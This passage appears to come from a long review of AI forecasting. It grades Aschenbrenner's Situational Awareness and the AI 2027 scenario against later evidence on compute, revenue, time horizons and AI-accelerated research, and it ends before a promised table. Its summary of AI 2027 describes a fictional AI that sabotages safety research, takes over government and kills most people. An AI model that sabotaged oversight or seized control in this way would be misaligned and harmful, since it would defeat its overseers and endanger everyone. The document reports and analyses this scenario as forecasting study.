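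In an addendum to the chapter, Aschenbrenner argues more carefully that we should be uncertain about how many OOMs AGI needs, rather than how many years, and that we are getting through OOMs unusually fast. He adds that spending cannot keep growing at this pace for long, so if AGI does not arrive within five to ten years, it may be a long way off.

This argument gives a probability rather than a date. Suppose someone in 2023 thought AGI needed between 0 and 15 OOMs more than GPT-4, with every amount equally likely. Since the trend adds 4.75 OOMs by the end of 2027, the chance of AGI by then would be about one in three. By December 2026 the trend would have covered about 3.7 of the 15 OOMs. If AGI has not arrived by that point, the chance that it will in the remaining 13 months is about 10% (1.1 ÷ 11.3). The range is invented, and the calculation ignores how much closer the models have come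 to doing a researcher's job. It shows that fast growth in computing can make AGI by 2027 plausible without making it likely.

### From automated researchers to superintelligence

The next chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, opens with I. J. Good's 1965 passage on the intelligence explosion but leaves out his condition that the machine be docile. Aschenbrenner adds numbers to Good's argument, estimating that by 2027 a company could have tens of millions of chips producing about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that equals about 170 million people thinking at once. He sets half of the chips aside for experiments and rounds the result to 100 million researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading company when he wrote.

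Aschenbrenner assumes that a million times more researchers would make research only ten times faster. At that speed, a decade of progress in algorithms, or about 5 orders of magnitude, would take a year or less. That would be another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but starting from AGI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* also examines whether better software could drive rapid progress on existing chips.

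He considers the shortage of computing for experiments the most important obstacle. A friend, James Bradbury, pointed out that tens of thousands of academics study machine learning but contribute little to the leading models, which he attributed to their lack of computing. Aschenbrenner replied that most academics had been working on the wrong problems and did not know the companies' methods. He also thought automated researchers could get more out of each experiment by avoiding bugs and predicting results.

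New ideas might also become harder to find. Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithms had become 100 times more efficient in four years, while the research staff at a leading company had grown perhaps tenfold. If ten times the effort produces a hundredfold improvement, and that improvement lets a company run 100 times as many automated researchers, progress sustains itself.

This calculation leaves out the growth in computing. By Aschenbrenner's own trend, the computing used for training also grew about a hundredfold in those four years. If computing for experiments grew at a similar rate, some of the improvement came from more chips rather than more people. The number of chips could not grow nearly as fast during an intelligence explosion lasting only a year. More efficient algorithms would partly compensate by reducing the computing each experiment needs, but the returns to research effort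 alone are probably lower than he estimates.

He also gave a slower timetable, in case the last parts of a researcher's job proved hard to automate:

| Period | State of automation | Speed of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2027 | Early automated engineers with blind spots | 1.5 to 2 times as fast |
| 2027 to 2028 | More than 90% of research automated | At least 3 times as fast |
| 2028 to 2029 | Full automation, then superintelligence | At least 10 times as fast |

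Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to bring as much technological progress in under a decade, during the 2030s, as the world made in the whole 20th century. Amodei made a similar forecast for biology four months later. But Aschenbrenner said little about medicine and didn't predict a cure for any disease. He named biology as a field where laboratory work and human experiments make automation harder, and thought regulation might keep AI from replacing doctors even if it were much better at the job. He expected economic growth of 30% a year or more, the level at which Cotra would call AI transformative.

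### Three outside gradings

Nathan Delisle checked the essay's growth rates in June 2025, a year after it was published, and found them roughly right. The computing used to train xAI's Grok 3 was about a third of an order of magnitude above the trend, while recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were a third to half an order of magnitude below it. The largest training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 advanced chips, compared with about 300,000 on the trend. Planned spending by four large technology companies was about $320 billion, close to the $300 billion Delisle took as the target for worldwide spending. Revenue was growing more slowly than the essay projected.

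Delisle's figure for algorithms needs correcting. He estimated that published improvements since GPT-4 had made training 3.5 to 10 times as efficient, and spread this over 15 months to get 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year. But GPT-4 was 27 months old by then, so the same gains come to between 0.24 and 0.44 OOMs a year, below Aschenbrenner's 0.5. Companies keep their best methods secret, so the true rate may be higher, but the published evidence did not confirm Aschenbrenner's figure.

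Jamie Harris's *How did Leo do* (March 2026) covered the whole essay. Harris had Claude compare the main claims with the evidence and Google's Gemini criticise the result. The clearest miss was revenue. Aschenbrenner had projected a rate of $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026, and the most generous estimate was $60 billion. One reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two before April was not bad, which was a fair point because the forecast was not yet due. At Aschenbrenner's pace of one doubling every six months, $60 billion in March would have become about $85 billion by the end of June.

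The most complete grading is *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), published in June, which judges eight predictions:

| Prediction | Grade in June 2026 | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track | Progress towards AGI |
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | On track | An input |
| Investment heads towards a trillion dollars a year | On track, ahead of projections | An input |
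| Open-source models fade and secret methods give America a lasting lead | Wrong | Competition |
| AGI by 2027 | Open | The AGI date |
| A US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open | The political response |
| An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Too early | What follows AGI |
| Superintelligence and a decisive military advantage in the 2030s | Too early | What follows AGI |

The three verdicts are not independent. The scorecard relies on Delisle's audit for its grade on effective compute, so an error in the audit could carry over into the scorecard. The scorecard's author also used Claude to gather evidence, as Harris had.

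### The verdict on open-weight models

Open-weight models are models that anyone can download and run. Aschenbrenner, who called them open source, expected them to have "a much harder time competing" as companies stopped sharing their methods. By June 2026 the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were only three to six months behind the best closed models and much cheaper, so the scorecard lists the prediction as wrong.

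The verdict depends on the grader's rule for ambiguous passages, which is to grade the meaning a careful reader would have taken from the essay in 2024 rather than the one that is easiest to defend now. On a narrow reading, Aschenbrenner claimed only that the very best models would stay closed, which is still true. The grader rejects that reading because the essay's policy advice needs the broader one. Treating AI methods as state secrets makes much less sense if anyone can download a model nearly as good a few months later. One critic of the verdict answered that open models were still far behind, and that investors would not invest heavily in closed ones unless their lead was valuable.

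One of Aschenbrenner's predictions is also harder to check because it is conditional. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he predicted that a few American companies would have an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more computing power "unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets". He expected them to leak those secrets within two years, and wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* that China could then match American models. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI*, a critique of several forecasts, interprets him as expecting open models to become irrelevant soon, but does not mention this condition when it quotes him.

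A careful reader in 2024 would have noticed that Aschenbrenner's forecast of a lasting American lead was conditional. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the government could run such an effort, judged that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. If so, the condition was not met, and the forecast can't be counted as wrong. His forecast that open models would struggle had no such condition in the first chapter, and it was wrong. Chinese companies also caught up partly in ways he did not emphasise, by inventing better methods themselves and, according to credible allegations, by training on the outputs of American models.

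The verdict still holds in December. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models, according to Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), and the best of them remain some months behind the closed ones. The scorecard's author would reopen the question if the gap passed about 18 months for two generations in a row. New American limits on renting advanced chips could widen the gap. The Business Times reported in "US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development" (November 2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access entirely.

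### Money, electricity and the government

In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner projected about $500 billion of AI investment in 2026 and $1 trillion a year by 2027. Spending was ahead of his projection in June, and borrowing has since grown as he expected. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' "Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges" (November 2026).

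His figures for 2030 look much less likely. He projected a single training cluster drawing 100 gigawatts, or 876 terawatt-hours over a year. The International Energy Agency expects all the world's data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's "IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030" (November 2026). If that forecast is even roughly right, no cluster of that size will be running by then.

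Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was probably too early, but not badly wrong. He predicted when a large technology company such as Google or Microsoft would earn $100 billion a year from AI. Anthropic, a much smaller company in 2024, reached an annual rate of $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after growing 47% in one quarter. If it grew as much again, its rate would reach about $100 billion in the fourth quarter, about half a year after his date.

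In *The Project*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thought defence contracts or a joint venture between companies and the government would be enough, without nationalisation. A federal commission on relations with China has recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", but the government has so far overseen AI models rather than built them. In June 2026 it set up a voluntary framework for seeing new models before release, and used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. Lawfare called the result de facto licensing in "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026).

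Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thought regulation would not be enough, so licensing should not count as such a project, but the wording is loose enough that a generous grader could count it in 2028. A fairer test would use his own details, such as whether the leading companies' core researchers have moved to a secure government site.

### What bears on the 2027 date

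Investment, chips and electricity are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. They show that companies can afford the growth Aschenbrenner projected and that investors expect it to pay, but a sceptic who thinks AGI needs 15 more OOMs could have predicted the same spending. Aschenbrenner's success as an investor is also weak evidence. Goldman (2025) reported in a Fortune profile that his hedge fund had reached $1.5 billion, but such a fund can profit from a boom in AI spending even if AGI is decades away.

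Models' capabilities are better evidence, especially where Aschenbrenner and the sceptics disagreed. He expected models to get past the shortage of training text, and they have kept improving quickly, including in mathematics. That should make anyone trust his method more.

His list of what models still could not do in 2024 is more useful for judging the date: think at length before answering, use a computer, remember things over the long term, or work alone for days. Thinking before answering is now routine, and models can use computers, though less reliably than people. Long-term memory was still among GPT-5's worst areas in 2025. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about a day and a half of human work, and Claude still needed an engineer's supervision to rewrite Bun.

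Aschenbrenner never specified how to tell whether an AI can "fully" do a researcher's work, so his AGI forecast needs a test. Cotra's threshold for almost full automation would work. A company meets it if it could do without its technical staff and lose little speed. Most of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a person's help in October, so meeting the threshold by the end of 2027 would require very rapid change. If no company meets it by then, the 2027 date will have been wrong, but his slower timetable, with full automation in 2028 or 2029, could still be right.

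## The AI 2027 scenario and its grades

Ten months after Aschenbrenner's essay, a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project forecast much the same events in a month-by-month story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Its stated goal was "predictive accuracy", and it included numbers so that readers could check it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong tournament record, worked on the model that predicted when the key AI systems would arrive. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

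### The story

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on building AI that can do AI research. Early in 2026, using its AI makes the company's software progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be with people alone, and by the end of the year 1.9 times as fast. Early in 2027 China steals the company's best model. In March OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. AI then takes over the rest of the research, and superintelligence arrives by about the end of the year.

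Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging research into its own safety, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company keeps racing, the AI takes over running the government and the economy, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works. The authors thought the first ending was more likely. Lifland said in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety, that they had tried to write a good ending with a longer slowdown but could not make the politics realistic.

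The title is often misunderstood. The team thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but gave it less than an even chance of arriving by the end of that year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the total chance reaches 50% only at the end of 2029. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing and had moved somewhat later by publication. Lifland's was around 2031. The team added a note explaining the difference in November 2025, seven months after publication.

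Some critics dismissed the whole exercise, and the linguist Emily Bender called it "Big Tech fan fiction", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A long, detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, and Lifland thought the particular goals that the AI develops in the story had only about a 10% or 20% chance of being right. But leaving out every unlikely event would also make a story unrealistic. Suppose some very strange event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A story that follows the most likely course each month would never include such an event, yet the chance of at least one in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%.

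Kokotajlo had also published an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that appeared in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He expected AI that reasons step by step, training runs costing $100 million and American limits on chip exports, all of which happened. OpenAI hired him a year after the essay appeared. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described it as close to a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. Alexander is not a neutral judge, since he co-wrote *AI 2027*, but the essay is public and anyone can check it. Kokotajlo also made mistakes, such as expecting AI propaganda to be more effective than it has been. He gave no probabilities that anyone could score, and one successful essay is a small sample of his forecasting.

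### How METR measures time horizons

The authors' model of when the superhuman coder would arrive relied mostly on METR's time horizons. METR collects software tasks and finds out how long each takes a skilled person, either by timing people or by estimating. It then has an AI attempt them all. AI usually succeeds on tasks that take a person a minute and fails more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a smooth curve to the results:

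p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the AI succeeds on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, meaning the task length at which p is 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. On that curve, the model would succeed on about a third of the tasks that take a person a 40-hour week.

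The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. It also depends on which tasks METR picks. Redwood Research estimated that horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks whose results are easy to check, and a half to a third as long on the ordinary internal work of AI companies. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP and worked at METR when he recorded the interview, pointed out that the human times come only from people who finished. If one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task in an hour, and an AI succeeds on 30% of such tasks, its horizon is under an hour, even though it is far more likely to succeed than a typical person.

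### From a long horizon to superintelligence

To predict when a superhuman coder would arrive, the authors had to decide how fast horizons would grow and what horizon the coder would need. They gave a 45% weight to doubling at a steady rate, 45% to doubling that speeds up, and 10% to growth that slows down.

Lifland defends the idea that each doubling of an AI's time horizon takes less time than the last. He argues that once an AI beats the best people at tasks of every length, there is no length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so its horizon is infinite. Doubling at a steady pace would never make the horizon infinite, so growth has to speed up at some point. He also thinks that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many new skills, while an AI that could finish a 100-year project would need few new ones for a 500-year project.

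The next part of the forecast is I. J. Good's argument with numbers attached. A supplement to the scenario gave each stage a date and a research speed, compared with people working without AI:

| Stage | Date in the story | Speed of software research |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times |
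| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

AI 2027 estimates how long people alone would take to get from one stage to the next, then divides that time by how many times faster AI makes research. If a step would take people ten years, AI that makes research 25 times as fast would finish it in less than five months. So the final stages take weeks in the scenario, even if they are much harder than the early ones. As in Aschenbrenner's forecast, a shortage of computing power for experiments could keep research from going that fast.

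### The wrongly drawn curve and other objections

The most detailed critique came in June 2025 from a physicist who blogs as titotal. He objected that the model's results depended mostly on the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, which had little evidence behind it. If the first doubling takes d months and each one takes r times as long as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after d ÷ (1 − r) months. With a first doubling of five months, that is 50 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and 500 months, or nearly 42 years, if each is 1% shorter. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula, so an AI that could only do one-second tasks today would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could do day-long tasks.

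Past data cannot determine r, because curves with quite different values of r look nearly the same in their early years. Lifland agrees that the curve's shape is very hard to set. He chose it mainly from his own sense of how much harder some tasks are than others, without looking at what date it would produce. He calls this difficulty one of the method's two biggest limitations, along with the very wide disagreement about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs.

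titotal also found that a graph the authors had shared online did not show what their model produced. They admitted the error. They had drawn the central curve wrongly, and it rose faster than the model's own.

The authors released a new model in December 2025. It ties time horizons to effective compute rather than calendar time, because spending and hiring cannot keep growing at today's rates. Lifland now gives a 90% probability that doubling times will shorten, so the critique did not change his mind about the shape of the trend. It did support his distrust of the model. In April 2025, the model's median date for the superhuman coder was December 2028 with his own inputs, but he forecast 2030 to allow for mistakes he had not found.

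### The authors grade themselves

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the story's numbers with what had happened. For each prediction Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a pace, where 1 means that reality is moving exactly as fast as the story and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The separate results varied a great deal:

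| Measure | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon | The model's curve | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| 80% time horizon | The wrongly drawn curve | 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Revenue of the leading company | $18 billion a year | About $20 billion a year |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
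| AI's speed-up of software research | Rising through 2025 | Well behind |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except for the largest training run |

SWE-bench was the clearest miss, with only about a fifth of the predicted gain.

Readers saw the wrong curve for time horizons, so 0.66 is the fair grade for what the authors told the public, and 1.04 is the fair grade for their model. Even 1.04 means less than it seems to. The best 80% horizon at the end of 2025 was about an hour, while the model's curve reaches three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Staying on it would take about seven doublings in a year, or one every seven or eight weeks. In April, the authors estimated one about every four months. As with Cotra's 24-hour forecast, METR may not have long enough tasks to measure how far progress has fallen short of the curve.

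The 65% figure comes from averaging within categories first and then across them. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and this method was meant to keep that topic from dominating. Across the individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. Averaging by category was reasonable, and it made the scenario look less accurate.

The blog Second Thoughts raised a better objection. By the authors' own estimate, the research speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted, and the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres. Research speed-up drives the whole second half of the story, so an average that counts it as one item among many hides the most important result. One of the authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Higher revenue is evidence that AI is useful, but customers can pay for coding help that does little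 to speed up AI research.

### Turning a pace into a date

In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the whole of 2027, 21 to 33 months after April 2025. Dividing these by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or December 2027 to July 2029, which is the authors' range of late 2027 to mid-2029.

They then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly. Simple division assumes that the gap between reality and the story stays the same size, but the growth behind the first year of the story may not last. Their adjustment ignores the possibility that AI will help design and build better chips, which would bring the dates forward again.

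The conversion is very sensitive to the pace. At 84%, the same arithmetic gives May 2027 to July 2028. The conversion also assumes the story's later stages would follow at the same relative speed. The 17% for research speed-up is a reason to doubt that.

In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%. Part of the change may come from their having dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench. They also listed new misses. In the scenario, China's government merges its leading AI projects in mid-2026, which has not happened. Their largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. The survey they had chosen showed no change.

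AI 2027 predicted that at the end of 2026 the leading company would be earning $55 billion a year and be worth $2.5 trillion. Anthropic passed the first figure in the third quarter, when it was earning at an annual rate of $68 billion. It was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press article "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (November 2026).

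### What other graders found

*Checking in on AI-2027*, a review from autumn 2025, found that nearly every prediction for August had come true by the end of September. A one-month delay over five months implies progress at about 83% of the predicted pace. These were the easiest predictions, since they were published only a few months ahead.

Johannes Haus, a consultant, runs an independent tracker of the scenario. In spring 2026 he had split it into 53 predictions and graded them as follows:

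| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 27 predictions, which is 51% of the total, 61% without the nine that nobody can test yet, and 87% without the "emerging" ones as well. Any one of these percentages could mislead a reader who sees it alone. Haus noticed that predictions about security and government were coming true early, while most of those about benchmarks were late. Newsroom America reported that by December he was tracking 66 claims and that, until a few weeks earlier, he had estimated that events were moving at about 70% of the predicted pace.

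FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compared the scenario's events with the news rather than measuring the pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed the most cautious dates to the original forecast, with a median of 2032 for the superhuman coder. A year later, it found an "unnerving number of parallels". In the scenario, an AI trained to write code is also good at hacking. Anthropic reported the same of Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The company in the scenario keeps its best model to itself, and Anthropic gave Mythos to only about 40 organisations.

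Some of the other matches are loose. AI 2027 predicted that people sympathetic to AI safety would lose their jobs or influence inside the project. FutureSearch counted the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic as a match, although that dispute was between the government and a whole company, and a judge blocked the attempt. Someone looking for parallels in a long story will find some. FutureSearch admitted that a story is hard to grade, and it moved its median forecast only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

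### The changing dates

The authors have revised their forecasts often. Since January 2026 they have used a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder, which they call the automated coder. It arrives when an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The medians moved like this:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
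| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

All the dates had moved later during 2025, partly because progress was a little slower than expected and partly because the authors built better models. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two main reasons for moving them earlier again in April. The authors now thought time horizons were doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

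It is a good sign that Kokotajlo's dates have moved both earlier and later. If a forecaster's dates always move the same way, we should expect the next move to be in that direction too, and the forecaster should already have made it. But his median moved by about two years in seven months, partly because of a personal impression of a single model. Dates that move this easily have little evidence behind them.

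In August the authors made three estimates of when the automated coder would arrive, one each from time horizons, revenue and the speed-up of coding. Kokotajlo found the agreement between them reassuring. But the methods were not fully independent, because the same person chose the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledged that they might have unintentionally leaned towards their existing views.

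The largest change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had given an even chance that it would arrive before 2029. The November update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

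These newer forecasts apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. In September, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The November revision was based mostly on new evidence about AI R&D uplift, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI's help. People use "uplift" for several different things. AI can make an engineer write code four times as fast while the company's models improve only slightly faster, because engineers do other things besides coding.

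The best early evidence was a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save time, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR's follow-up found that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part in a study where they would sometimes have to work without it.

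Surveys of AI companies' staff give much higher numbers. The Anthropic staff who used its coding tool most estimated their uplift at 1.25 times in September 2025, and a survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4 times. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged such a survey weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, the wording of its questions and people's poor record of estimating their own speed. The 2025 trial is the clearest example of people misjudging their speed.

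The forecast shifts by about 20 months depending on whether the uplift estimate comes from the trials or the survey. The simplest version of the August model assumes that the gain, meaning uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches 20 times. Kokotajlo used an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. With the same doubling time, the date becomes May 2029 if uplift in August was really 1.2, as the more favourable trial result suggests, or September 2027 if it was 4, as the survey suggests.

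#### METR at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a METR team spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed study of AI R&D acceleration by outsiders with access to the inside of a leading company. It concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

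METR's main estimate, based on an index of benchmark scores, is that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

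Doubling overall AI progress implies a much larger speedup in researchers' labour. Cotra (2026) estimated that speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* by working backwards from the doubling. Algorithms supply only part of the growth in effective compute, so they would have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

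Lifland and colleagues took 80% of the extra speed and estimated that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which they judged to be five months ahead of the scenario. AI 2027 predicted 1.9 times for the end of 2026, but only for software progress, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If software normally supplies half of all progress, it would have to go about 2.4 times as fast to raise the total to 1.7, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7. In February the research speed-up had been the scenario's worst result among the big drivers, but by November it seemed to be ahead of schedule.

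There are good reasons for caution:

- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check the central judgement.
- The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models in the index, and different ways of doing the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- The index covers well-specified tasks, whose answers are easy to check and on which AI does best.

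METR would not be surprised by an overall figure of 1.3. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would then be only about 1.24.

The authors' own model is another reason to doubt the measurement. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. When something that unlikely seems to happen, either the model or the measurement is wrong. The authors mostly attributed the mismatch to the model, and offered several possible explanations without settling on one. Since the measurement is so uncertain, they should probably have given more weight to the possibility that it was wrong.

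Some independent evidence is consistent with METR's estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, argued that a very large rise in Anthropic's code output suggests that AI is helping researchers with more than coding, because faster coding could raise that output only so far if the rest of their job were a strict bottleneck. One reader replied that a company may simply be testing more ideas and finding good ones about as often as before.

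#### Google's different answer

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's October report. In November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building newer AI was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" in The News International.

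The two statements could both be true if AI's help grew quickly in the autumn, or if Kavukcuoglu meant faster releases rather than faster growth in ability. A formal report with a measured index deserves more weight than an interview, particularly when faster progress is good publicity. But DeepMind's report is a self-assessment, like the surveys of Anthropic's staff. It would be most useful for METR to repeat its study at Google and OpenAI, using one index for all three companies. For now, the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is fairly strong for one company on one kind of task, and mixed elsewhere.

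### Whether institutions set the pace

In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan agree with the AI Futures Project that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how long people and organisations take to change how they work than on what AI can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check, on which AI does extremely well, and open-ended ones.

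Revenue, investment, coding and hacking have roughly kept pace with the AI 2027 scenario, but MIT Technology Review found that its social, economic and regulatory predictions had missed badly, according to Newsroom America's summary.

The reply is that an intelligence explosion would happen inside an AI company, where institutions have the least power to slow it down. A hospital needs regulators, trained staff and new procedures before it can use AI to treat patients. An AI company only has to let its engineers use its model, and leading companies already have AI write most of their code. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay the benefits, including any cures, but it would not stop AI companies from building better models.

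That is right about adoption, but it doesn't address open-ended work. Choosing experiments and noticing misleading results are open-ended tasks. METR measured Anthropic's progress on tasks that are easy to check, so both sides would expect to see that doubling first. Evidence that AI can choose research directions as well as the best human researchers would favour the AI Futures Project. A widening gap between benchmark scores and the share of research that AI can do without people would favour Kapoor and colleagues.

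The two camps disagree less than their reputations suggest. In a joint article in November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan and several of the people who wrote AI 2027 agreed that AI as strong as the scenario describes would not be an ordinary technology if it arrived soon, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad.

Kokotajlo has also debated Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress. Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo saw more than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Erdil saw about a 20% chance. If this happens before 2029, the odds should shift towards Kokotajlo's view by a factor of more than 2.5, and otherwise they should shift towards Erdil's by a factor of more than 1.6.

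For 2027, Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence, while Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and AI that can control a robot well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

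## Expert panels and forecasting tournaments

Most of the forecasts so far came from people who already had strong views on AI. Panels and tournaments put the same questions to many people, then score the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the two most useful ones for AI. Its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, was one of the researchers who first identified superforecasters.

### The 2022 tournament

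The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

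Four of the 38 concerned tests of AI. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and QuALITY a test of understanding long passages. The fourth was the year in which AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had put on what happened:

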